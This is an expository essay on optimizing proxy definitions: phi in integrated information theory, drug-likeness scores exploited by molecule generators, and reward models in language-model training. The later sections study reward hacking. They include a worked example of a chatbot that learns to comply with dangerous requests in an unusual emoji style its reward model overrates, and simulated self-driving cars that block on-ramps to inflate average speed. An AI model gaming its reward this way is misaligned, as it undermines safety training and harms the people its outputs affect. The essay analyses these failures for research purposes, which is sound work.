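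### When a formula may overrule intuition

Both sides compared phi to temperature. Aaronson imagined a scientist with a new definition of temperature whose thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice. People would reject the thermometer, because part of what they mean by "hotter" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Physicists now define temperature in a way nobody would have guessed from everyday experience, but boiling water is still hotter than ice under their definition. Aaronson thinks that "consciousness" likewise refers partly to something that people have and toasters lack. He applies Carnap's similarity requirement, but emphasizes the clearest cases instead of most cases.

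Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate under Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch, drew a different lesson from temperature. He argued that Lord Kelvin's contemporaries must have found it odd that even the coldest thing they had ever touched contained a good deal of heat, and that perhaps it is no odder for simple devices to contain a little consciousness. Aaronson replied in *Integrated Information Theory* that he had never objected to small amounts. He said a fairer comparison would be a theory on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder.

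A reader of Aaronson's blog raised a harder problem for his thermometer analogy. People can feel the temperature of many things, but each person observes only their own consciousness. If the only hot object people could feel were an electric kettle, they would expect heat to require a plug and a switch, and would feel sure that a frying pan could never be hot. Aaronson agreed, but said that a theory should be compared with the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. The kettle example shows that confidence about unfamiliar objects can be misplaced, but not that any particular formula is right about them.

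In Carnap's example of the heated room, people have three good reasons to believe the thermometer over their skin. The thermometer agrees with their skin when the difference in temperature is large. People can explain why their skin misjudges the room, since someone who has just come in from the cold is comparing the two. And thermometers that work on different principles agree with one another. The first reason may also apply to phi, at least for brains. But nobody has explained why people would be wrong about the grid in particular. When a reader mentioned the value of reaching one concept by several routes, Aaronson replied that he knew of no second route to phi.

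A precise definition of an everyday concept can reasonably settle cases that the concept leaves unclear. Aaronson would welcome a formula's answers about fish, fetuses or coma patients if it got the clear cases right. The disagreement is about whether a grid is a clear case. Tononi and Koch (2015) observe that people become less confident in attributing consciousness to others as those others become less able to describe their experiences. A motionless grid is very unlike anything that can describe its experiences, so perhaps the everyday concept doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Even then, phi's success with human brains would be weak support for its result on the grid, because many formulas would fit the same evidence. For example, a formula that counted integration only in living tissue would agree with phi about sleep and the cerebellum but give the grid a score of 0.

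The philosopher Adam Pautz is less troubled by the grid's strangeness. In comments in Horgan's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, he says that perhaps people should accept a theory with odd predictions if it fits the data and is more elegant than its rivals. But he doesn't understand what it would mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a person who is fully awake. It can't mean that the grid has ten times as many experiences or hears sounds ten times as loud. He thinks the theory has no clear subject unless its proponents can say what the grid has ten times as much of.

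### Tests on human brains

The theory has many competitors. PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* cites a 2024 count of more than 200 theories of consciousness. In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory after the first results of a large experiment, because in their view the experiment hadn't tested the theory's central ideas.

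The full results came out in Nature two years later, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Proponents of integrated information theory and of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, had agreed beforehand with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex, where its proponents expect phi to be high because dense local connections form something like a grid.

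The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols that resembled letters. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 participants, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients.

The results were mixed for Tononi's theory. A program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, compared with about 70 per cent using prefrontal electrodes, and combining the two did not improve accuracy. Some areas at the back also stayed active for as long as the image was visible, as the theory predicted, although only 25 of 657 electrodes there showed this. But the theory also predicted lasting synchronization between areas that process simple visual features and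 areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchronization, which they consider the most direct challenge to the theory. The workspace theory had a comparable failure. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity both when an image appeared and when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the planned analysis.

Proponents of integrated information theory responded that the experiment might have missed the synchronization because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but say that no earlier study had tested the prediction under better conditions. They give no overall verdict on either theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, proponents of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the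 data, and the more important lesson concerns the measurements. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, describe a further test in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026).

The experiment has little bearing on the grid. The researchers tested predictions about where and when consciousness should show up in a human brain, without calculating phi. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that theorists could respond to bad results by revising their claims about the brain and keeping the mathematics. A perfect result for integrated information theory would have added to its successes on ordinary cases, which Aaronson's argument allows for.

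### Phi as a goal

Accepting that the grid is conscious had few consequences for Tononi. It added one surprising belief about one kind of object, nobody had to build the grid, and he could always change his mind. But an agent told to increase phi would build grids. It might prefer expanders where it could wire them, because doubling a grid's phi takes four times as many gates, while a good expander's phi grows in proportion to its size. Either way, it would have no reason to devote resources to people or animals unless they helped to build circuits.

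If Aaronson is right about the grid, the regret is almost total. If Tononi is right, the agent has created a great deal of consciousness, but not necessarily any worth having, because phi measures the quantity of consciousness and not its quality. As a commenter on Aaronson's second post pointed out, even if a grid experiences empty space, it may not be able to feel pain or anything else that people care about.

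The theory's rule about overlapping systems could make the outcome worse. Pruss imagines an enormous grid of people who each count how many of their neighbours are smiling. By his calculation, a large enough crowd would have more phi than any of its members. The crowd would then become conscious and its members would lose consciousness. This example also lacks feedback, so the result might not hold under the full theory. But the full theory does imply that people would lose consciousness if they became parts of a system with more phi than they have. An agent that wanted one system with the highest possible phi would count that as progress.

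People could not easily correct the agent by watching what it did, because no instrument shows whether a grid is conscious. Anyone who reads "Soap. Of. Blue." can tell that the readability score has failed, but here Neth's remedy of stopping when things get worse would not help. Aaronson's method doesn't depend on seeing the failure. It works out on paper which system would probably score highest, while people can still decide not to use the definition as a goal.

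Griffith and Aaronson agree that phi could at most be a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one. If the theory treated phi as only necessary, it would no longer imply that the grid is conscious, and Aaronson's counterexample would no longer count against it. An agent rewarded for phi would still build the grid, because the change affects only what people may conclude from a high score.

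## Drug-likeness scores as targets for molecule design

Chemists have run optimizers on definitions of a promising drug for years and can look at the results, whereas nobody has built a machine to maximize phi. Their programs, called generators, propose molecules, score them and base the next batch on the best ones. Making and testing a real molecule can take days or longer, so a search through thousands of candidates needs a score that a computer can calculate from the structure alone.

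Many of these scores are based on the concept "drug-like", which roughly means having the general properties of medicines that people can swallow, whatever disease they treat. The best-known definition is the Rule of Five, which Christopher Lipinski and his colleagues published in 1997. By this rule, the body is more likely to absorb a molecule poorly if it has at least two of these features: a molecular mass above 500, a logP above 5, more than five hydrogen-bond donors, or more than ten hydrogen-bond acceptors. LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in fat than in water. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the molecule's concentration in octanol, an oily liquid, to its concentration in water, so a logP of 5 means the concentration is 100,000 times higher in octanol.

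Lipinski meant the rule as a guideline, but chemists routinely use it as a filter. Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues observe in *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs* (2012) that new compounds have become larger and more fat-soluble since the rule appeared, although the average compound still passes it. Larger, more fat-soluble compounds are more likely to fail at every stage of clinical development. A pass-or-fail rule treats all compounds within its limits as equally good, so it gives chemists no reason to stay well inside them.

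### A score fitted to approved drugs

Bickerton and colleagues proposed a continuous score instead, the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED). They took 771 approved oral drugs and recorded eight properties of each: molecular mass, logP, hydrogen-bond donors, hydrogen-bond acceptors, polar surface area, rotatable bonds, aromatic rings and structural alerts. The alerts are 94 chemical groups that may be reactive, cause mutations or behave badly in the body. For each property, they fitted a smooth curve to the histogram of the drugs' values and scaled it to peak at 1. The height of the curve at a molecule's own value is the molecule's desirability, d, for that property. QED is the weighted geometric mean of the eight desirabilities:

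QED = exp(Σ wᵢ ln dᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Bickerton and colleagues chose the weights by searching for sets that maximized an entropy measure across the 771 drugs and averaging the best thousand, rather than by relying on opinions about which properties matter most. Structural alerts received a weight of 0.95 and polar surface area 0.06, because among real drugs the other properties already carry most of the information in polar surface area.

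The molecules an optimizer produces may not follow that pattern. Suppose a molecule is ideal on seven properties but has a desirability of only 0.01 on the eighth. Its QED is 0.33 if the eighth property is structural alerts, but still 0.93 if it is polar surface area.

QED does reasonably well on ordinary cases. Bickerton and colleagues tested whether it could separate 771 oral drugs from 10,250 other small molecules from a database of protein structures. At a threshold that accepted as many of the drugs as the Rule of Five did, QED was 48 per cent better than that rule at rejecting the other molecules, but only marginally better than a rival rule based on flexibility and polarity. The test was also fairly easy, since 554 of the 771 drugs had been used to fit QED's curves, and the other molecules included buffers used to grow crystals.

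A survey of 79 chemists at AstraZeneca provides more independent evidence. Each chemist looked at about 200 compounds and said which ones they would be willing to work on. The compounds they accepted had an average QED of 0.67, and those they rejected as too complex averaged 0.34. The remaining rejected compounds, most of which the chemists considered too simple, must have averaged about 0.58, so QED is much better at detecting molecules that are too complex than those that are too simple. It also gives very low scores to some successful drugs, such as 0.11 for the antibiotic rifampin. Carnap's similarity requirement allows for such exceptions.

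### Endless chains and typical drugs

Penalized logP is a much cruder score. It is logP minus the number of large rings and a synthetic accessibility score, which runs from 1 (easy to make) to 10 (very difficult). Researchers added the two penalties because plain logP favours long carbon chains and large rings, as *Multi-view deep learning based molecule design and structural optimization* (2022) explains.

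Penalized logP was never an adequate description of drug-likeness. Most oral drugs have a moderate logP, and QED and the Rule of Five both count a very high one against a molecule. Researchers still use penalized logP, mainly to compare generators. *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026) tests language models, including GPT-5.2, on modifying 100 molecules to raise their penalized logP.

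The penalties don't prevent long carbon chains from scoring well. RDKit, the free software that researchers commonly use for these scores, estimates logP by adding up a contribution from each atom. A carbon atom in a plain chain contributes 0.144 and each of its two hydrogens 0.123, so every extra CH₂ group adds 0.39. A chain of 1,000 carbons has a logP of about 390. It has no rings to be penalized and can lose at most 10 points for being difficult to make, so its penalized logP is at least 380, and a longer chain would score higher. No chemist would want such a molecule as a drug, since it is essentially a piece of polyethylene.

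*Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) lists the best scores that several generators have reached. Published papers usually rescale the terms of penalized logP, so the scores below are not directly comparable with the 380 above.

| Generator | Limit on size | Best penalized logP | Best QED |
|---|---|---|---|
| JT-VAE (2018) | No | 5.30 | 0.925 |
| GCPN (2018) | Yes | 7.98 | 0.948 |
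| MolDQN (2018) | Yes | 11.8 | 0.948 |
| MARS (2021) | No | 45.0 | 0.948 |

JT-VAE had no size limit either, but it probably didn't search as hard as MARS. *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper that introduced MolDQN, describes the winning policy as "adding carbon atoms wherever possible" and says the resulting molecules are obviously not drug-like.

A size limit changes the form of the problem without solving it. In *Probabilistic hypergraph grammars for efficient molecular optimization* (2019), the maximum number of atoms determined the generator's highest score. With a limit on the length of the written formula, the generator in *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) produced long chains of sulfur, as earlier methods had. *TRACE* (Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most 60 non-hydrogen atoms. The best molecules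 from its two leading generators averaged 59.2 and 59.8 atoms, and the higher-scoring generator sometimes used unusual groups rich in phosphorus. The logP values that RDKit assigns to each atom probably explain the choice of elements. A sulfur atom adds about 0.65 to logP and a phosphorus atom 0.86, so when the number of atoms is limited, both raise the score more than a CH₂ group does.

QED behaves very differently as a target. Three of the four generators in the table reached 0.948, and none went higher. The highest-scoring approved drug, the antidepressant paroxetine, has a QED of 0.935. Each curve peaks near the most common value among drugs, so the molecules that maximize QED are typical in every respect: medium-sized, moderately fatty, not too flexible and free of structural alerts. Muthyala and colleagues found QED of little use for comparing generators because the strongest ones all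 quickly approached the top of the scale.

An upper limit alone does not make a score safe to optimize. The Flesch score also has one, but only texts unlike anything a competent writer produces reach it. QED peaks in the middle of the ordinary cases, so raising a molecule's score moves it towards known drugs, at least in the eight properties QED covers.

Many molecules have the same values for all eight properties, and some of them are unstable or nearly impossible to make. In all their main benchmarks, including QED, Muthyala and colleagues excluded molecules that looked too difficult to make. More importantly, QED doesn't measure whether a molecule has any effect on a disease. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimization drives an omitted feature to its minimum because the feature uses up a budget. Maximizing QED creates no such pressure against medical usefulness, but it doesn't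 reward it either.

### Control scores

To find a drug for a particular disease, chemists need to score each molecule's activity, meaning how well it acts on the relevant protein. The score usually comes from a classifier trained on molecules that laboratories have already tested. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a molecule generator optimizes such a score.

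They used public data on three proteins. Two of them, EGFR and JAK2, are enzymes that send signals in cells, and the third, DRD2, is a dopamine receptor. For each protein, they divided the tested molecules at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and trained three classifiers:

- The target classifier learned from the first half, and its score was what the generators maximized.
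- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

Each classifier was a random forest, and its score was the share of its decision trees that classified a molecule as active. If a molecule scores well because of features that make it active, all three classifiers should score it highly. A high score from the target classifier alone suggests that the generator has found a quirk of that classifier or its training data.

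Renz and colleagues ran three types of generator ten times on each protein. The target score rose steadily, while the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, the gap was larger for the data control than for the model control, so quirks of the data mattered more than those of the model. Many high-scoring molecules also contained groups that a medicinal chemist would reject, such as reactive dienes and nitrogen-fluorine bonds.

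They recommended stopping a generator when the control scores stop rising. This is a version of Neth's remedy of stopping when things get worse, but a second classifier replaces human judgment. The drawback is that the data reserved for the control can't be used to improve the target classifier.

### Disagreement before optimization

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) replied in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that the generators might not be the cause of the problem. Renz and colleagues had assumed that the three classifiers agreed about ordinary molecules with high scores. Langevin and colleagues checked this by setting aside a tenth of the data before training, adding close chemical relatives of those molecules to enlarge the sample, and comparing the classifiers on it.

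The classifiers already disagreed, and the average difference between the target score and the data-control score grew with the target score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, the best of these molecules had target scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data-control scores below 0.2. A generator that raised the target score without exploiting anything would therefore still have produced molecules with much lower control scores.

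Langevin and colleagues then used the set-aside molecules to estimate the range of control scores to expect at each target score. The control scores in the original experiment never fell below that range. The test was lenient because the range seems to cover 95 per cent of individual molecules, and an average can drop considerably without leaving it. Langevin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the classifiers' initial disagreement explains the gap by itself, though they acknowledge the generators may still have exploited quirks.

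In their second experiment, the researchers used classifiers that did agree on ordinary molecules. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they kept the data but used more trees and required each final branch of a tree to cover at least three molecules instead of one. They also started the generators from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample from a large database. This time the control scores kept up with the target score. Because both the classifiers and the starting molecules changed, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

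The original classifiers had looked interchangeable because their overall accuracy was similar. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier judges the few highest-scoring molecules, which are the ones a generator keeps. Only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR data were active, so each half of the data had about 20 active examples to learn from. If Langevin and colleagues are right, the definition was already unreliable for the highest-scoring ordinary molecules, and a closer check of those molecules would have revealed this without running a generator. Renz and colleagues' result would then not be an example of a definition that describes activity well but fails under optimization.

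Classifiers can agree and still be wrong. Even in the repaired experiment, one generator produced molecules with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues call highly non-drug-like. All three classifiers learned from the same kind of data and represented molecules in the same way, so they could make the same errors. Control scores can reveal errors peculiar to one classifier, but a chemist has to find the errors that all three share.

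### Keeping the search near the data

If a classifier is reliable only for molecules like those it was trained on, one can restrict the generator to similar molecules. Chemists call the region where a predictor is reliable its applicability domain. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for keeping generated molecules within several such domains at once.

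The goal was to design molecules that inhibit EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs, and that also resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. A separate predictor estimated each of the three properties. A molecule is inside a predictor's domain if its Tanimoto similarity to the nearest molecule in that predictor's training data is above a threshold. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The reward is 0 unless the molecule is inside all three domains, in which case it is a geometric mean of the predicted properties, each converted to a desirability as in QED.

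The thresholds are hard to choose. If they are too high, the three domains may not overlap, and if they are too low, the predictions are unreliable. An outer search therefore runs the generator with different combinations of thresholds to find one where both the thresholds and the rewards are high. It selected 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability.

Without the restriction, the generator found molecules that had excellent predicted properties but looked nothing like known EGFR inhibitors. With it, the predicted properties were still good, and the molecules contained quinazoline, a double ring typical of existing inhibitors. In another run, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed the approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and the generator produced one of them, gefitinib. They also tried removing 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets,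 and the generator rediscovered several inhibitors with high measured activity.

Rediscovering gefitinib is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the method can find new drugs. Yoshizawa and colleagues removed the drugs from the predictors' data, but they trained the generator on about 224,000 molecules from the public database ChEMBL, which may have included gefitinib. The only evidence for the new molecules is predictions. Staying close to the data makes those predictions more believable but does not confirm them.

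The drawback is that the generator can't propose anything very different from what chemists have already tested. A molecule with a similarity of 0.65 to its nearest neighbour in the EGFR data gets no reward, even if it would make a better drug than any known one. Yoshizawa and colleagues report that their molecules extended into unexplored regions, but a molecule can pass a formal novelty test without being interesting. Renz and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called AddCarbon, which inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. The program got a perfect novelty score on a standard benchmark that counted a molecule as new unless it exactly matched a known one.

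The restriction also gets weaker as the list of requirements grows. When Yoshizawa and colleagues optimized 13 properties instead of three, most of the thresholds had to be low. Similarity is itself only a proxy for reliability. Chemists know of many "activity cliffs", where a small change in structure causes a large change in activity, so a predictor can be badly wrong about a molecule that differs only slightly from its training data.

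A search that has to stay close to a reference point can still drift far if that reference point changes. Yoshizawa and colleagues measured distance from a fixed set of tested molecules, much as some penalties hold a language model near its starting point. The generator that Muthyala and colleagues built instead looks for molecules similar to the best one found so far. They used it to modify iron phthalocyanine, a catalyst that degrades when it loses its iron atom. The candidates' median similarity to the original molecule fell from 0.59 in the first round to 0.19 in the eighth, when their median similarity to the current best molecule was about 0.69. This drift did no harm because they scored every candidate with a quantum-mechanical calculation instead of a predictor trained on similar molecules. A predictor that was reliable only near the original would have been far outside its domain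 by the eighth round, although no single step was large.

Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest using physical simulations where data are lacking, since simulations don't depend on resemblance to known molecules. But a generator can also exploit simulations, such as docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of generators in drug design, warns that a generator may raise the docking score by attaching long, flexible carbon chains, which touch the protein in more places but make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes.

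## Reward models and graders as definitions of a good answer

The classifiers that guide molecule generators learn from laboratory tests which molecules are active. Developers of language models use a similar program, called a reward model, to judge answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

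A reward model is a precise definition of "good answer" that a computer has learned from examples. Developers usually test it on new pairs of answers that people have already ranked. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. This measures how well the definition describes what people prefer, but only for the kinds of answers included in the test.

### From comparisons to a score

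The usual way to fit a reward model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, goes back to a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is about 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 and 3.05 if it trails by 3.

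The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The comparisons also provide little information about answers unlike any that people compared, so the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations.

Developers commonly optimize the score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model over many rounds so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model departs from the starting model.

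### A large model in place of people

Measuring how optimization affects the real quality of answers would require people to judge a great many answers at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It ranked 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these rankings to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized for the proxies' scores using two methods and checked the results with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell.

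They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For each answer that the optimized model writes, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root and the starting model's average gold score is 0, then the gold score after best-of-n selection is

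R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which optimization improves the answers at first, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β. The following figures use made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
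| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the best number of answers to choose from is about 150, and choosing from 60,000 gives a worse answer despite the extra work. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results when they then tested it with 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, d(α − β ln d), and needs a much larger divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

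Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a penalty for diverging from the starting model left the gold score at any given divergence unchanged, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

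The decline in the gold score can't be simple regressional error, which would never lower it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline mainly to extremal error. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The paper also notes that its curves resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted features.

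The gold model is only a precise stand-in for what people want, so the experiment can't reveal errors that the gold model and the proxies share. The models are also old, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and still found a regular relationship. Its law also accounts for the amount of preference data, and explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

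Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold scores. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

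### Low error and high regret

Gao and colleagues' experiments show that a proxy can fail, but not how accurate it would have to be to rule out failure. In a summary of a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) examine what a low average error on the training data guarantees. One of their examples is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests but could comply with them in many unusual styles. A small version of this example, with invented numbers, shows how their main results work.

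| Response to a dangerous request | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Complies in plain English | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Complies with a cat emoji in place of every space | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward is wrong only about the emoji answers, so its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. It correctly ranks 99.75 per cent of pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer picked at random from the data. But a chatbot that maximizes this reward will always comply in emoji style, which is as bad as any response can be.

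A low enough error would prevent this. For the emoji answer to score at least as high as the refusal, the reward model's errors on the two must add up to at least 1. This raises the average error least when all of it is on the rare answer, where it adds 0.001. Any reward model with an average error below 0.001 will therefore lead to a refusal. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if the training data give every option some positive probability, a low enough error will always keep regret below any chosen limit. But the required error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest option, and a language model can write so many different answers that the required error is far too small to reach in practice.

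Suppose instead that the developers fix the tolerated average error at 0.001. If emoji answers make up one in 10,000 of the training data, a reward model can overrate them by 2 and still have an average error of 0.0002. In general, the guarantee fails whenever some sufficiently bad behaviour makes up a smaller share of the data than the tolerated error. Collecting more emoji answers would solve this case, but bad answers may be disguised in other ways. If there are more than 1,000 disguises, at least one must make up less than 0.1 per cent of the data, however the developers divide it, so no data set can guarantee a good result at that tolerance.

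A penalty for departing from the starting model does not remove the difficulty. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best strategy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/λ). Suppose the starting model gives the three responses in the same proportions as the training data. The optimized chatbot then writes the emoji answer 97 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, but only 0.4 per cent of the time with λ = 1. If the reward model gave the emoji answer 10 instead of 2, the chatbot would write it 92 per cent of the time even with λ = 1, and the average error would still be only 0.01.

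Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this too. For any fixed penalty and tolerated error, some data sets permit high regret. They also show that a low enough error guarantees an improvement on the starting model, provided penalized training had room to improve it.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues point out that neural networks often do better than the worst case. But they think such errors might help explain why people keep finding jailbreaks, unusually phrased requests that get a chatbot to break its rules.

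### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

In the emoji example, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward across the starting model's answers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. They call a score a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with true reward under some reference behaviour, such as the starting model's. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to behaviour that earns less true reward than the reference behaviour. The starting chatbot earns an average true reward of 0.6 and the fully optimized one earns 0, so the example meets their definition of reward hacking.

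The definition needs the correlation because otherwise any harmful goal would count as a hacked proxy, including the exact opposite of what the designer wants. It also needs the comparison to the reference behaviour to clearly separate a hacked result from a mediocre one. This comparison is close to Neth's actual proxy loss, since it measures the outcome against the starting point rather than the best possible outcome. A proxy that passes this test may therefore still have high regret.

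Laidlaw and colleagues' main example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, so the average speed rose even though the drivers on the ramps were stuck indefinitely.

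They also prove that a suitable penalty can prevent this. Let r be the correlation, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference behaviour. Then

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures distance from the reference behaviour. It averages how many times more likely each outcome has become, then subtracts 1, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose that under the reference behaviour, the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r, and the proxy reward has standard deviation σ̃. If the average proxy reward then rises by more than σ̃√(1 − r²) times √χ², the average true reward must have risen too. This suggests subtracting √χ², weighted by σ̃√(1 − r²), from the proxy reward being optimized.

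In the emoji example, the recommended weight is about 0.063, and the best strategy under this penalty is to write the emoji answer only about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent under a KL penalty of weight 0.1. Going from 0.1 per cent to 97 per cent makes the emoji answer about 970 times more likely. This change measures roughly 7 in KL divergence and roughly 970 in chi-squared divergence.

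But the designer has to know r to choose the weight. A sample of a few hundred answers from the starting chatbot would probably include none in emoji style. The correlation in that sample would then be exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The theorem is sound, but estimating r from ordinary cases brings back the problem the penalty was meant to solve.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in simulations. Besides traffic, they simulated an insulin pump, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, and a chatbot, where a larger reward model provided the true reward. The table shows the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

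| Training | Traffic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference behaviour) | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | (same as above) |

The insulin results show why it matters what the penalty measures. A pump that gives slightly less insulin each time never takes an unusual action, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions misses this, while a penalty that also covers the situations the pump brings about catches it. For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two penalties are equivalent, but they may differ for AI agents that take many steps.

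All the penalties prevented the collapse in the chatbot's true reward, but they raised it by much less than unpenalized training lowered it. The difference between the two chatbot penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best weight they found for each penalty, which they could identify only because they had access to the true reward.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

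Developers choosing a reward model usually look first at its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. The language model learns from differences between the scores of the answers it currently writes. If those answers all get nearly the same score, the model has little to learn from, even if the scores rank the answers correctly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that grows tenfold when the variance of these scores falls by a factor of 1,000.

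To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model with several reward models and used another, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They made one of the reward models by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate. The language model improved much more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of its answers correctly. In the first couple of rounds, one of these less accurate reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one round, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. The negative correlation isn't a general law, since they tested few reward models and had designed one of them to be accurate but slow.

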